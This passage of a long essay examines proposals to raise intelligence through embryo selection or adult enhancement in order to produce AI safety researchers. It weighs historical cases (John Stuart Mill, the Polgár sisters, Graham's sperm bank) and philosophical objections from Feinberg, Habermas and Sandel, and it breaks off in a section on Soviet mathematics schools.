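Most of these difficulties would shrink if someone found a way to enhance adults. An organiser could look for people who had already shown commitment to safety work, ask whether they wanted to take part, and then raise their intelligence. With embryo selection, parents choose an embryo for intelligence about twenty years before anyone can tell whether the child will be committed to safety work.

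An organiser who enhanced 100 existing safety researchers would immediately have as many enhanced safety researchers as 10,000 births would produce by the first section's calculation. None would work on capabilities unless they later moved into that field. Unlike embryos, the volunteers could consent, and the organiser could raise their intelligence in small steps and stop if something went wrong.

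*Upgrading the AI Safety Community* suggests something similar, with people already in the field benefiting first. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* gives more detail on how to choose whom to enhance. It concerns brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer, and proposes looking for people who have spent long careers helping others, understand their own minds well and are described favourably in interviews with close friends and relatives. They would be enhanced in groups, so that the others would notice if one person began to drift in a strange direction. The paper acknowledges that this still requires trusting somebody to be good.

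A commenter there suggested a better test: whether the candidate had kept promises that required sacrifice, without expecting a reward. The proposal's author agreed but had no principled way to select for this. The author was fairly confident that Yudkowsky had this kind of commitment but knew of nobody else who would be a good starting point, so the test would not identify enough people to fill an institute.

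Even a good test would measure only what a person valued before the enhancement. Someone who becomes much more intelligent may see AI safety differently or get bored with it, and the organiser could not take the intelligence back. According to the proposal on brain-computer interfaces, greater self-understanding should make values more stable, but nobody has enhanced a person this much, so there is no way to check.

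An organiser who wanted to start now could use only embryo selection. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan argued in 2023 that editing genes in adults' brains might raise their intelligence considerably. They believed that very few living people had the intellect to protect the world from AGI. Denecke told Mother Jones that their company, Bootstrap Bio, has since closed for lack of money.

### What nobody has worked out

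Neither Benson-Tilsen's essays nor Yudkowsky and Soares's pages contain a detailed scheme for getting enhanced people into safety work. They don't specify who would approach these people, at what age, with whose money, or what would happen to anyone who refused. On a page appealing to scientists, funders and policymakers, If Anyone Builds It recommends ten works, including a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on repeated embryo selection. It describes all ten by the biology or technology they cover.

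For Benson-Tilsen the gap follows from his principles, since he wants parents to choose genes and the children to decide for themselves what to make of them. Other people may think that recruitment is unnecessary. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* and its comments include a version of this view, in quotation marks, that people who are able enough will find their way into the field without being recruited or trained. A note beside it points out that the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches techniques for clearer thinking, had for years been a source of recruits for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So the institute, where Benson-Tilsen once worked, did not rely only on able people finding it by themselves.

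A plan could now compete for some funding. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT (2026), invited applications to a round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He is one of several people who recommend projects to the funder, and has no final say over the grants. Most of the areas he lists are technical, such as engineering chromosomes and understanding the brain, but he also asks for work on strategy, ethics, policy and governance. That work could include a proposal on how enhanced people might come to choose safety research, and who could properly encourage them.

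## Children raised or bred for a purpose: Mill, the Polgár sisters and Graham's sperm bank

People have tried before to raise or breed children for a particular purpose. James Mill educated his son to carry on a programme of political reform, László Polgár trained his three daughters at chess to prove that he could make them geniuses, and Robert Graham opened a sperm bank that he hoped would supply the world with scientists and leaders. Only Graham tried to influence the children's genes, and nobody knows whether he made any of them more intelligent. All these children have grown up, and several have said what they thought of the plan, whereas nobody selected as an embryo for intelligence is old enough to do that yet.

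### John Stuart Mill

James Mill was a Scottish writer in London and an ally of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged laws and actions by whether they produced the greatest happiness. Soon after his first son was born in 1806, Mill challenged an aristocratic acquaintance to "a fair race" in educating their sons, to be settled in twenty years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*. By 1812 he had a more definite aim. When Bentham offered, half joking, to become the boy's guardian if Mill died, Mill took the offer seriously and replied that the two of them might then leave a successor worthy of them both.

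The son described his education in his *Autobiography*, published in 1873, just after his death. He began Greek at three, from word lists his father wrote on cards, and Latin at seven. He worked at the table where his father was writing a history of India, and interrupted him to ask about every Greek word he didn't know, because there was no Greek–English dictionary. On walks before breakfast, he told his father what he had read the day before. He started logic at about twelve, and at thirteen he learned political economy from lectures his father gave on the walks. He wrote up each lecture the next day and rewrote it until it was clear, and his father later used these accounts as notes for a textbook. Other people in the circle were evidently following the experiment. Sir Samuel Bentham, Jeremy's brother, asked how the boy's studies were going, and the boy replied in a letter in July 1819.

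James Mill also controlled most of his son's life outside lessons. John Stuart had hardly any toys or children's books, grew up without religion, and was kept from hearing praise whenever his father could prevent it. James would not tell him anything he could work out for himself, and John Stuart thought this was why the method succeeded. He also believed any child of average ability could have done as well, which is hard to accept given that he went on to write *A System of Logic*.

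The boy took up the cause willingly. When he was fifteen his father gave him Bentham's work on legislation, and he came away from it with what he called a creed and even "a religion", which he thought a person could make it their life's purpose to spread. He founded a small Utilitarian Society and wrote thirteen articles for the *Westminster Review*, which Bentham funded. James, who had also directed his upbringing and schooling, considered making him a barrister, but in May 1823 got him his first job, at the East India Company, where Mill worked directly under him. Mill stayed at the company for 35 years.

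In the autumn of 1826, when the twenty years of the race were up, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened at once, and realised that he would not. For months he felt that he had nothing to live for, and he doubted that he could bear it for more than a year. He kept working out of habit, and gave speeches that he could barely remember afterwards. He said nothing to his father, because he thought he would not understand and didn't want to hurt him with the news that his father's plans had failed.

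Mill traced the problem to his education. His teachers had used praise and blame, reward and punishment, to make him take pleasure in the good of humankind. He now thought that feelings attached to a goal in this way were artificial, and that the habit of analysis wears them away because it teaches people to separate ideas that only training has joined. His father had drilled him in analysis from early childhood, before the feelings were strong enough to survive it. Mill wrote that he was left with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail", meaning that he had been trained to work for the good of humankind but had no real desire to do it.

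If Mill was right, anyone who hopes to raise an alignment researcher has a problem, because alignment research needs the same habit. A child who learns to find the weak step in any argument will eventually look for one in the argument for spending her life on AI safety. But this is one man's theory of his own depression, built on the psychology his father had taught him. Mill supposed that many other people had been through something similar. Years of overwork, fear of his father and having no friend to confide in might explain his depression just as well.

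Mill began to recover within about six months, when he read a French memoir and cried at the passage where a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family. He had relapses, some lasting months, and credited Wordsworth's poems, which he first read in 1828, with ending them.

Mill came out of it with different opinions. He still held that happiness was the test of conduct, but now thought that people found it only by aiming at something else. He now considered poetry and feeling very important, though his father regarded passionate emotion as a form of madness. When the historian Thomas Macaulay attacked James Mill's essay on government, the younger Mill decided that both men were wrong and that his father's premises were too narrow. His practical politics hardly changed, and he remained a radical and a democrat. He later wrote *On Liberty* and sat in Parliament.

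James Mill therefore got a reformer, though a less obedient one than he had planned. A philanthropist who paid for a future safety researcher's education might welcome a similar result. If today's researchers are as stuck as Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky say, a pupil who kept her teachers' goal but rejected their methods would be more useful than an obedient one. She might equally reject the goal, and her teachers could not choose in advance which she would reject.

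Mill said that he had a happy childhood and that his father's method was mostly right, but he couldn't decide whether he had gained or lost by his father's severity. He was loyal to his father but couldn't say that he loved him tenderly. Later they rarely discussed their differences, because Mill expected only pain from doing so.

John Sterling, who became a close friend, told him that people had thought of him as a "made" man, able only to repeat the opinions stamped on him. Mill had worried about much the same thing. During his relapses it oppressed him that other people and circumstances had formed his character and that he had no power over it. He eventually concluded that a person's own desires are among the causes that shape character, so that someone whom others have formed can still alter the result. An enhanced person who learned that her parents had chosen both her genes and her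 career might find this comforting, provided that they had left her some room to change course. (The philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's claim to such room the right to an open future.)

### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, decided before he had children that early, intensive training in one subject could turn any healthy child into a genius. He and his wife Klára, a teacher, chose chess after their eldest daughter, Susan, took a liking to a chess set at about four. They taught Susan and her younger sisters, Sofia and Judit, at home in Budapest in defiance of the communist authorities. The girls often practised for eight hours a day, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Bringing Up Genius*.

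The Polgár sisters succeeded at chess early. Longreads' *The story of the Polgar sisters* (2012) describes a New York tournament at which Susan, then 16, beat several adults and appeared on the front page of *The New York Times*. Sofia, 11, won most of her games. Judit, 9, played five people at once without looking at the boards and beat them all. Susan went on to become a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, and may have been the first woman to earn it, according to *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Judit is the strongest female player in history and at her peak ranked eighth in the world among men and women. Sofia became an International Master, the next title down from grandmaster.

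The two most successful sisters have defended their upbringing. Susan has said that her father could have put her into any field, but that she chose chess herself because the pieces were toys to her at four. She was still involved in chess at 36, when Flora's *The Grandmaster Experiment* described her weekly lectures at her own chess club in New York. Judit said in a 2012 interview that she had been happy in a closed family circle and a world of chess. She also called such a childhood fragile, said that parents had to know its limits, and was glad that it had not turned out badly for the three sisters.

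The Polgár sisters' contentment is some evidence in favour of their upbringing, and it distinguishes them from Mill, who spent part of his twenties in despair. But the plan worked for them. A daughter who had practised for eight hours a day and become a mediocre player might remember it differently, and nobody would have asked her. A four-year-old who chooses among the things in her parents' house has also given only weak consent to a career.

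The three careers are closer to one test of László's theory than to three, because the sisters had the same parents, home and training, shared half their genes, and the younger two grew up with a very strong player to learn from. There was also no control group, as The Chronicle of Higher Education points out and László knew. If the sisters were born with unusual gifts, ordinary lessons might have produced one champion, though three seems unlikely.

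Chess also suited the method unusually well. A game ends within hours, nobody disputes who won, and the player can go back over the moves to find her mistake. A child who practises all day gets thousands of such corrections by adulthood, and her father can see within months whether a new exercise helps. An alignment researcher can spend years on an idea without learning whether it is any good, and on the advocates' view the test that matters comes only once. Parents could train a future alignment researcher in mathematics, where she can check her answers, but they could not tell from her results whether she would be good at alignment or would still want to do it at 25.

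Another reason for the sisters to stay in chess was that skill at it is of little use for anything else. By 16, Susan was far better at chess than she was likely to be at any other occupation, and no employer could offer her ten times the money to use the same skill for the opposite purpose. AI companies can make that kind of offer to a mathematician. Eight hours a day of mathematics and programming would prepare a child for capabilities research just as thoroughly as for safety work, so early specialisation would tie her to safety much less firmly than it tied the Polgárs to chess.

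### Graham's plan and his donors

Graham made his fortune by inventing shatterproof plastic eyeglass lenses. According to Salon (2005), he believed that prosperity had reversed human evolution and that unintelligent people were multiplying. In 1980 he opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in California, which the press called the Nobel Prize sperm bank. David Plotz, the journalist who investigated it, told WNYC Studios' *Seminal Influence* that Graham wanted to breed a cadre of future scientists, leaders and politicians who would reverse the decline. His fear was different from the fear of uncontrolled AI, but his remedy was of the same kind, which was to produce very intelligent children and let them deal with the problem as adults. This makes the Repository the closest precedent for selecting embryos to make AI safe.

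Graham at first hoped to use only Nobel laureates' sperm, but very few laureates took part. The only one who openly admitted donating was William Shockley, a physicist notorious for his racism, and no child came from his donations, according to The A.V. Club's *David Plotz*. Graham widened his search to other scientists, mathematicians, businessmen and star athletes. He did not pay them. Washington Monthly's *Who's Your Daddy* (2005) reports that he flew across the country to take candidates to expensive dinners, where he flattered them into taking part. He also wanted intelligent mothers, preferably members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.

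Mothers chose their donors from Graham's catalogue. Afton Blake, a psychologist in Los Angeles, came to him because two other sperm banks had told her almost nothing about their donors, while his catalogue listed their professions, achievements, looks and health. The Repository's rules excluded unmarried women, but she got past the checks. According to *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity*, Plotz's 2001 profile in Slate, she first tried a Nobel laureate donor without success and then picked Donor Red No. 28, a science professor who had won prizes for playing classical music. Nothing in the profile suggests that she shared Graham's ambition for humankind.

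It is possible to estimate roughly how much intelligence a donor like this could add:

expected gain ≈ ½ × h² × D

D is how far the donor's IQ lies above the average, and h² is the share of the variation in IQ that comes from genetic effects that add together. The formula includes a half because the donor supplies half of the child's genes. If h² is 0.5 and the donor has an IQ of 145, the child's expected IQ is about 11 points higher than with an average donor. With a donor at 130, it is 7.5 points higher, close to the 7 points that Nucleus's figures imply for the best of ten embryos. So Graham's method may have been at least as powerful as the embryo selection on sale now, if his donors really had IQs that high. A man can win an Olympic medal or build a business without such an IQ.

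### What became of the children

Counts of the births differ. In 2001 Plotz first reported more than 240 children, then 219 two months later. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *A Eugenicist Engineered Me to Be a Genius Baby* (2020) gives 215.

Graham had no part in raising the children. He adored Afton Blake's son Doron, whom he regarded as his best result, but he only sent him books and took the family out to dinner. Graham died in 1997, before any of the children were old enough to have careers. The bank closed two years later with its records sealed and the children's fate unknown, according to Penguin Random House, the publisher of Plotz's book.

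Plotz asked the families to come forward, and nine of them, with 15 children aged 6 to 19, told him about themselves at length. In May 2001 he reported in Slate that half a dozen of the parents claimed perfect grade averages for their children. One girl was an outstanding singer and her sister an outstanding dancer, a 14-year-old boy traded stocks, and another teenager was studying quantum theory. The families had volunteered, Plotz had spoken directly to only three of the children, and he had no test scores. He called what he had gathered "anecdote, not data". In a 2004 *Guardian* article, quoted in IFLScience's *What Happened to the Children of the Nobel Sperm Bank*, he judged the children he had found somewhat above average, with a few brilliant ones, many very good students and some mediocre ones. He gave much of the credit to their mothers, who were the kind of people to seek out such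 a bank and then sign their children up for music lessons.

One of the boys, whom Plotz called Jon, planned to attend both college and a school for professional wrestlers. When he was 16, his mother decided to tell him that his biological father was a donor from the genius bank, because she wanted him to know that he "had more potential than that". Jon looked up the Repository, concluded that Graham "was pretty much a Nazi", and started to work a little harder at school. Telling him about his genetic origins did have some effect, but it was his mother who used them to steer him, and she wanted a better future for her son, not to reverse the decline of humankind. Most of the children Plotz learned about did not feel that their parents had pushed them harder because of their origins.

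Doron Blake came closest to what Graham had hoped for. He used a computer at two and showed great talent for mathematics and music. When he was six, a tester put his IQ at around 180, although Blake said he had been too bored to finish the test. He later won a full scholarship to Phillips Exeter, one of the best schools in the United States. At 18 he was studying comparative religion at Reed College, had given up mathematics and science, and hoped to return to Exeter as a teacher.

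"It was a screwed-up idea, making genius people," he told Plotz. He thought that a high IQ didn't make anyone good or happy, and that a loving family which put no pressure on him mattered more. He resented how much people expected of him, though not having come from the bank, and said the expectations made him feel less free to be what he wanted. He wondered whether he might have been drawn to science if he had not been a prodigy at it as a child. That remark is a reason to be cautious about telling a gifted child that she was born to save the world.

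Blake's case is unusual even for the Repository. His mother set no rules and let him follow his own interests, but she put him on television as a newborn, and he estimated that he had given about 100 interviews by the age of 18. Plotz thought that growing up in public had made Blake resist people's expectations. The other families said they kept their children anonymous because of what had happened to him. His case is therefore much better evidence of what publicity and expectation can do to a child than of what selecting a donor does.

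Even less is known about the children's lives since then. Bernard Goldberg mentions in *Bernie's Time Machine* that Blake is now a father of two. Nick Isel, whom Plotz wrote about under another name when Isel was a teenager, has spoken publicly about his origins as an adult, including for the Center for Bioethics and Culture in 2020. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 200 or more children became scientists or leaders, although all are now adults and the oldest are in their forties.

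Graham had scaled back his aims before he died. According to Plotz, he began with an experiment to prove that genes control intelligence, which failed because he had no proper comparison group. He also wanted the cadre of leaders and scientists, and in 2001 it was too early to say whether that had worked. In the end he was content to help couples have a child who might be healthier or cleverer. In The Harvard Crimson's *Shopping for Sperm*, Plotz said that eugenics had changed from a public enterprise into a private one, controlled by parents in their own interest. The same change had happened inside Graham's own organisation. He had no way of making the mothers or the children share his mission, so it became a service for parents, much like the one Nucleus and Herasight now sell.

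### How much three stories can prove

One example can prove that something is possible. Mill's life shows that a father can give a child a purpose that lasts, in outline, into old age, but also that the child can lose all feeling for it at twenty and later revise it without his father's consent. The Polgárs show that parents can choose a field before a child starts school and see her reach the top of it, apparently without making her miserable. Doron Blake had the ability Graham wanted but no interest in using it as Graham wished.

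Upbringing may well direct a career where selection does not, but these cases are weak evidence for that. James Mill and László Polgár taught their children every day and largely got what they wanted, whereas Graham sent books. This fits the ordinary observation that children pick up interests from the people around them. But John Stuart Mill and the Polgár sisters are in the story because they became famous at what their fathers had chosen. If 1,000 fathers tried László's method and ten of them raised a champion, journalists would write about the ten, and someone who had read only about them would think the method never failed. We don't know how many fathers have tried, so we can't say whether the real success rate is one in two or one in a thousand.

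We at least know roughly how many children were born through the Repository. They also weren't selected for fame, since few outsiders have heard of most of them. A researcher who traced them all could work out what share went into science. That figure would reflect their mothers' influence as well as the donors' genes, but it would be the closest thing anyone has to real data on the share of enhanced people who enter technical research. This share is the second factor in the first section's calculation, where the 20 per cent figure was invented for illustration.

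## Whether anyone may choose a child's purpose before birth

Even if James Mill's method or Robert Graham's had worked every time, people could object that neither man had the right to choose a child's purpose. Philosophers have developed several versions of this objection, mostly in debates about deaf parents, designer babies and religious upbringing. They disagree about what the wrong is, and so about which acts are wrong. For example, someone can consistently approve of choosing an embryo for its intelligence and still condemn telling the resulting ten-year-old that she must work on alignment.

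### Feinberg's right to an open future

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, belong to children and adults alike. Others, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, are ones a small child can't yet exercise. Feinberg thought these rights are held in trust for the child until she grows up, and that other people can violate them before then. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum 2014) recounts Feinberg's example that cutting off the legs of a two-month-old who can't walk yet would already violate the infant's later right to walk down the street.

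The bioethicist Dena Davis applied the idea to genetics. Some deaf couples ask genetic counsellors to help them have a deaf child. Counsellors are supposed to let clients decide, but many find this request deeply troubling. Davis (1997), in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argued that counsellors should weigh the parents' autonomy against the child's own future autonomy rather than against the child's welfare. In a longer article of the same title, Davis extended this approach to choosing a child's sex and to testing children for diseases they may get as adults.

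Selecting an embryo for general intelligence seems to pass Davis's test easily. A very intelligent child can still become a carpenter, but a less intelligent one may be unable to become a mathematician. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015), expects enhancements of this kind to "open more life-plans than they block". *The Parental Obligation to Expand a Child's Range of Open Futures* (Schmidt, 2007) went further than Davis and made widening the range a duty. But more options don't always make a person freer if they replace the one she wanted. Embryo selection can also add only a few IQ points today, so it would widen the range only slightly.

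Feinberg discussed Amish parents who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, and objected that such an education fits a child for only one way of life. Rearing a girl to solve alignment looks like the opposite case, because she would study mathematics and programming, and at 22 she would have more careers open to her than most graduates. Her parents would narrow what she wants to do and feels allowed to do much more than what she is able to do.

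The right to an open future gives her little protection against that. Millum points out that adults have no right to stop others from influencing their preferences. A friend who persuades someone to give up whisky by explaining the evidence on alcohol and cancer does nothing wrong, although hypnotising him without his consent would be wrong. A right that children hold in trust for their adult selves can't be broader than the adult right, so it can't forbid parents to shape preferences either. Brainwashing is different because it damages the child's capacity to decide anything. Feinberg said that parents may, and should, make every reasonable effort to pass on their values, though elsewhere in the essay he seemed uneasy about how much upbringing determines character.

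Millum doubts that Feinberg proved children have a right to an open future. He argues that respecting autonomy means respecting what a person decides now. If Amitabh refuses to lend his pen on Monday but agrees on Tuesday, Bailu may take it on Tuesday, even if Amitabh would have refused again on Wednesday. So a child's ability to make her own choices later doesn't show that it is wrong for others to make them for her today.

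The content of the right is also unclear. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. On that reading, a mother who moves to another city for a better job violates her son's rights if his new school teaches one fewer language. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg think children need only a reasonable range of options. Millum finds this sensible but says it doesn't follow from Feinberg's argument. In *No right to an open future*, he concludes that the justified claims can rest on the child's interests and other rights that nobody disputes.

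His criticism of the proof is convincing, but it does little to support a parent who has a mission in mind for a child. A parent who lets a daughter learn only what AI safety requires, or keeps her from meeting people who doubt that AI is dangerous, acts against her interests whether or not she has a right to an open future.

In a later paper, *The Parental Investment Factor and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Davis (2009) argued that when parents spend a lot of money and effort to get a child with particular traits, their ordinary hopes tend to turn into a sense of entitlement. She worried less about parents who were having IVF anyway for medical reasons. By her reasoning, an infertile couple who also screen their embryos for intelligence are a smaller worry than a fertile couple who go through IVF because they want a child who will help save the world.

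### Habermas on the author of a life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to the genetic choice itself. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, was writing about what he called liberal eugenics, in which parents choose their children's genes in a market and the state leaves them to it. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* separates two arguments in the book. One is about what an enhanced child would feel free to do:

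1. Parents who choose a trait have a purpose in choosing it, and after the birth the purpose becomes an expectation that they have of the child.
2. The child may want something else.
3. She can argue with her upbringing, because parents bring children up largely by talking to them. She can't argue with her genome.
4. So if she rejects the plan, she still carries it in her body. She will find it harder than an ordinary rebellious teenager to believe that she is free to refuse.

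The other argument is about how she could think of herself at all:

1. Other people shape everyone's character. To see herself as the author of her life, a person must be able to think of herself as something more than what they made her.
2. Birth allows her to do this, because she came into the world with a nature that nobody had chosen.
3. If her parents chose that nature, their purposes reach back to before her birth, and she has no earlier self to appeal to.
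4. She may therefore be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing terrible diseases, since parents can assume that any child would agree to that. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* argues that this exception is hard to reconcile with his second argument. If a person needs an unchosen nature to feel free, a child whose parents removed a disease gene lacks one too.

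Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher who co-wrote *From Chance to Choice* (2000), dismissed the argument as "profound-sounding rhetoric about freedom". A more useful reply is that upbringing also shapes children without their consent. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand who defends liberal eugenics, holds that if parents may give a child some trait by changing her surroundings, they may also do it by changing her genes. (Agar doesn't think that anything goes. Russell Blackford, another philosopher, notes that he opposes some hypothetical uses of genetic technology.)

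Habermas anticipated this reply. He said that a child can respond to her parents' choices about her upbringing, but never to a choice they made before she existed. This is a good answer for a fifteen-year-old but a poor one for a toddler, who learns a language, fears and loyalties long before she can discuss them. It also commits Habermas to condemning any upbringing that the child can't answer. Even at twenty, for example, John Stuart Mill could not bring himself to tell his father about his crisis.

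Genes don't dictate careers, either. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* objects that Habermas keeps writing about genetic programming although the genome is only one of many influences on how a person develops. Habermas denied being a genetic determinist, and Wienmeister (2022) defends him on this in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*. Habermas's argument needs only that the child knows someone chose her genes for a purpose and thinks of herself differently as a result.

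It is hard to say what purpose a child's genes for intelligence could carry. One couple might choose an embryo hoping for a safety researcher, and another might choose the same embryo hoping for a rich surgeon. The child would learn which purpose her parents had in mind from what they said. In embryo selection, chance produces every available genome and the parents only pick one, whereas editing replaces part of what chance produced. According to *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024), Habermas opposed both selection and enhancement when the aim was not therapeutic, but his argument about authorship fits editing better.

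Doron Blake's account is the nearest thing to evidence about how selected children see themselves. He resented people's expectations of him but not his origins in Graham's sperm bank. One man's testimony can't refute Habermas, but it suggests that parents' demands do more damage than their selections. Árnason (2014), in *From species ethics to social concerns*, similarly thinks that Habermas's arguments operate partly at too deep a level.

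### Sandel's objection to mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, rejects the argument from autonomy. No child chooses her own genes, he points out in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), so parents who choose them haven't taken a choice away from her. He objects instead to the parents' attitude. He thinks good parents both accept a child as she is and help her become better. Parents who design a child, in his view, forget to accept her because they want to master something they ought to receive as a gift.

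Sandel finds the same fault in parents who use no technology but fill a child's week with tutors and coaches. The similarity leads him to distrust such parents, whereas Agar would treat it as a reason to accept genetic enhancement. By Sandel's standard, László Polgár, who decided to raise geniuses before he had any children, is more at fault than a couple who glance at an intelligence score while checking embryos for disease.

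Parents worried about AI might answer that they don't want mastery over anyone and would be delighted if the world didn't need saving. That clears them of vanity, but they would still want the child as a remedy for something, which is far from accepting her as a gift. In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, Benson-Tilsen lists objectification, treating a person as a thing, among the intuitions against selection, and says such intuitions almost always point to something real.

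Whether these parents would love their children less is partly a factual question, and Sandel offers no measurements. In *Sci Fi Parenthood and the End of Love*, Cutas (2025) disputes the claim that people who select embryos reveal a defect in their love. Parents can want a particular kind of child very much and still adore the one they get. It would help to know how parents react when a child they chose for her intelligence wants a career they didn't expect, such as pastry cook, but the children of Nucleus's customers are still too young for that.

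### Choosing a child for other people's benefit

Some philosophers think parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Julian Savulescu proposed this principle, which he called procreative beneficence, in 2001. It supports selecting for intelligence only if intelligence makes people's own lives go better. It gives parents no reason to want a safety researcher, and may give them a reason not to want one if the work is as frustrating and frightening as some researchers report.

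In "Procreative Altruism" (2013), Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder argued that parents have significant moral reason to select a child whose existence they can expect to benefit other people more, or harm them less, than the alternatives. This is the closest philosophy comes to justifying the plan that Hsu attributed to his clients. *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* explains that such principles assume the couple will have a child and concern only which one.

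Philosophers disagree about whether parents should weigh society's interests when they choose a child. Robert Sparrow, in *Human Enhancement and Sexual Dimorphism*, writes that the idea should be extremely controversial. It revives the reasoning of the eugenicists, who also wanted births to serve the public. But Cavaliere (2019), in *The problem with reproductive freedom*, argues that reproductive choices affect the whole population, so an ethics concerned only with the parents' interests is inadequate. One can accept her point and still refuse to let a government act on it. Douglas and Devolder were describing a reason for parents to consider, and other considerations, such as the child's own health, can outweigh it.

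Procreative altruism might not even favour selecting for intelligence. In the first section's invented example, enhanced people were three times as likely to go into capabilities research as into safety work. If capabilities research is as dangerous as the advocates believe, then on those figures parents who selected for intelligence alone could expect to make the world less safe, unless they had some reason to think their own child would be different.

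This is also an argument for selecting for altruism. *Great minds think different* assumes both principles to explore what they imply for choosing psychological traits. Procreative altruism plainly extends to concern for others, if a score could predict it. In principle it also extends to an interest in AI safety, although no score can predict that.

Selecting for a cause would be a worse bet than selecting for altruism. An altruistic adult in 2050 can work on whatever matters most then. A fascination with AI safety, if her parents could somehow give her one, would be useful only if they had guessed correctly what the world would need. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the fascination would make her three times as useful as altruism would if they were right, and no use if they were wrong. Her parents would have to be more than one-third sure of their guess about the world 25 years from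 now for the fascination to be the better choice.

Selecting for values is also morally different from selecting for abilities. Greater intelligence helps a person get whatever she wants, but parents who select for values are deciding what she will want. She may well approve of the result, but her approval proves little, since her parents chose the values she judges it by. Defenders can reply that leaving values to chance isn't fair either, and that nobody objects when parents try to make a child kind. That seems right about kindness, which has a place in almost any life. The reply is much less persuasive about devotion to a single field of research, where Habermas's picture of a plan written into someone's body would be accurate, though it usually isn't.

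### The child who would not have existed

A woman whose parents selected her as an embryo for her intelligence can't say that their choice left her worse off, as long as her life is worth living. If they had chosen differently, the clinic would have transferred another embryo, and she would never have been born. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, called this the non-identity problem. For the same reason, parents who ignore Savulescu's principle don't wrong the child they have, which is why *Procreating in an Overpopulated World* describes such principles as impersonal.

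The problem mostly disappears with gene editing. An edited embryo could have developed unedited, so the person it becomes can compare her life with one she might have had, though a very extensive edit might make it doubtful that she would have been the same person. The ethics paper *There is a difference between selecting a deaf embryo and deafening a hearing child* argues that a person can accept the selection and condemn the deafening.

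However, a child might be wronged without being harmed. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a slaveholder has offered to buy it. The child would not otherwise exist, and its life may be barely worth living, yet almost everyone would say the couple did something wrong. A comment under a blog post by Kazez (2010), *ethics of procreation*, compares the case to a flight attendant who bars a Muslim passenger from a plane out of prejudice. The plane then crashes, so the attendant has saved the passenger's life but has still wronged him.

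Followers of Immanuel Kant would say that the slave's parents treated their child merely as a means. An answer on the website AskPhilosophers suggests that a child born to serve someone else's ends could suffer this wrong later, even if not at birth. But parents who would love their daughter just as much if she became a pastry cook are not using her merely as a means, whatever they hoped for when they chose the embryo.

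The non-identity problem does not excuse what parents do after the birth. A ten-year-old girl already exists, and she would go on existing if her parents stopped telling her that humankind depends on her. She can therefore claim harm in the ordinary way, by comparing her childhood with the one she would have had without the pressure. She does not owe her parents the mission just because they would never have had her without it. Kavka's couple could say the same to their child, and it would not give anyone the right to keep the child in slavery.

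### What parents may say and do

The principles proposed by Savulescu and by Douglas and Devolder are about which embryo to choose, so neither gives parents authority over the child once born. The other views do apply to the child's upbringing. None of these philosophers was writing about AI safety, so the entries in the table are inferences from their principles.

| What the parents do | Right to an open future, in its moderate form | Habermas | Sandel |
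|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her why they chose her embryo | Permitted | Risky, because the knowledge may make her feel unfree, though without it she can't answer them | Permitted, but their reason for choosing may already have been wrong |
| Teach her about AI risk | Permitted, if she also hears from people who disagree | Permitted, if she can argue back | Permitted |
| Expect her to do safety work | Permitted, if she can still prepare for other work and refuse | Wrong if she can't reject the expectation | Wrong if they can't accept her refusal |
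| Impose the career | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The hardest question for Habermas is whether parents should tell a child that they selected her. A child who never learns this can't feel bound by their reasons, but secrecy would also prevent the conversation that he thinks makes upbringing acceptable, and she might find out later anyway. Parents who do tell her could also explain how often the scores used to select her mislead, since she may have no special gift to feel obliged about.

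Teaching a child about AI risk is the easiest option to defend, since parents tell their children about climate change and war. They would have to present it honestly, including that many informed people think the danger is exaggerated, and they should probably wait until she is old enough to disagree with them. A five-year-old cannot weigh the evidence when she hears that a machine may kill everyone and that her parents had her so that she could stop it.

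The views give parents the least precise guidance about expectations, because families rarely state them outright. A father can say that he will be happy whatever his daughter does, but brighten only when she talks about mathematics. Money can also turn an expectation into something close to an imposed career. If her parents will pay for university only if she studies for safety work, she is free to refuse, but she may have to give up the degree if nobody else will pay.

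## Soviet mathematics schools and assigned jobs

The Soviet government had more power over careers than parents do, because it could stop every employer in the country from hiring someone. From the early 1930s until 1991, it assigned most graduates of full-time courses their first job. From the 1960s it also had special schools that trained some of the best mathematicians in the world. The schools probably deserve much more of the credit for Soviet success in mathematics than the job assignments do, so the Soviet example may not show that a state could put enhanced people into safety research by assigning them jobs.

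### From the olympiad to the first job

A gifted pupil in Moscow in the 1960s might start in a "circle", a free after-school group for children who liked mathematics. The best went on to olympiads, competitions with a few very hard problems. They could also apply to one of the new schools specialising in mathematics and physics. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's great mathematicians, led the campaign for these schools and founded a boarding school in Moscow for pupils from the provinces. A similar one opened near Novosibirsk, in Siberia.

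*Specialized Schools for Mathematics as a Mirror of Change in Russia* (Karp, 2005) describes how the schools taught. Several university students often helped with a single class. Pupils worked out for themselves results that children elsewhere memorised, then looked for more general versions. The schools also had unusual freedom in choosing staff. Some principals did not belong to the Communist Party, and one teacher had spent years in a labour camp and never finished a degree.

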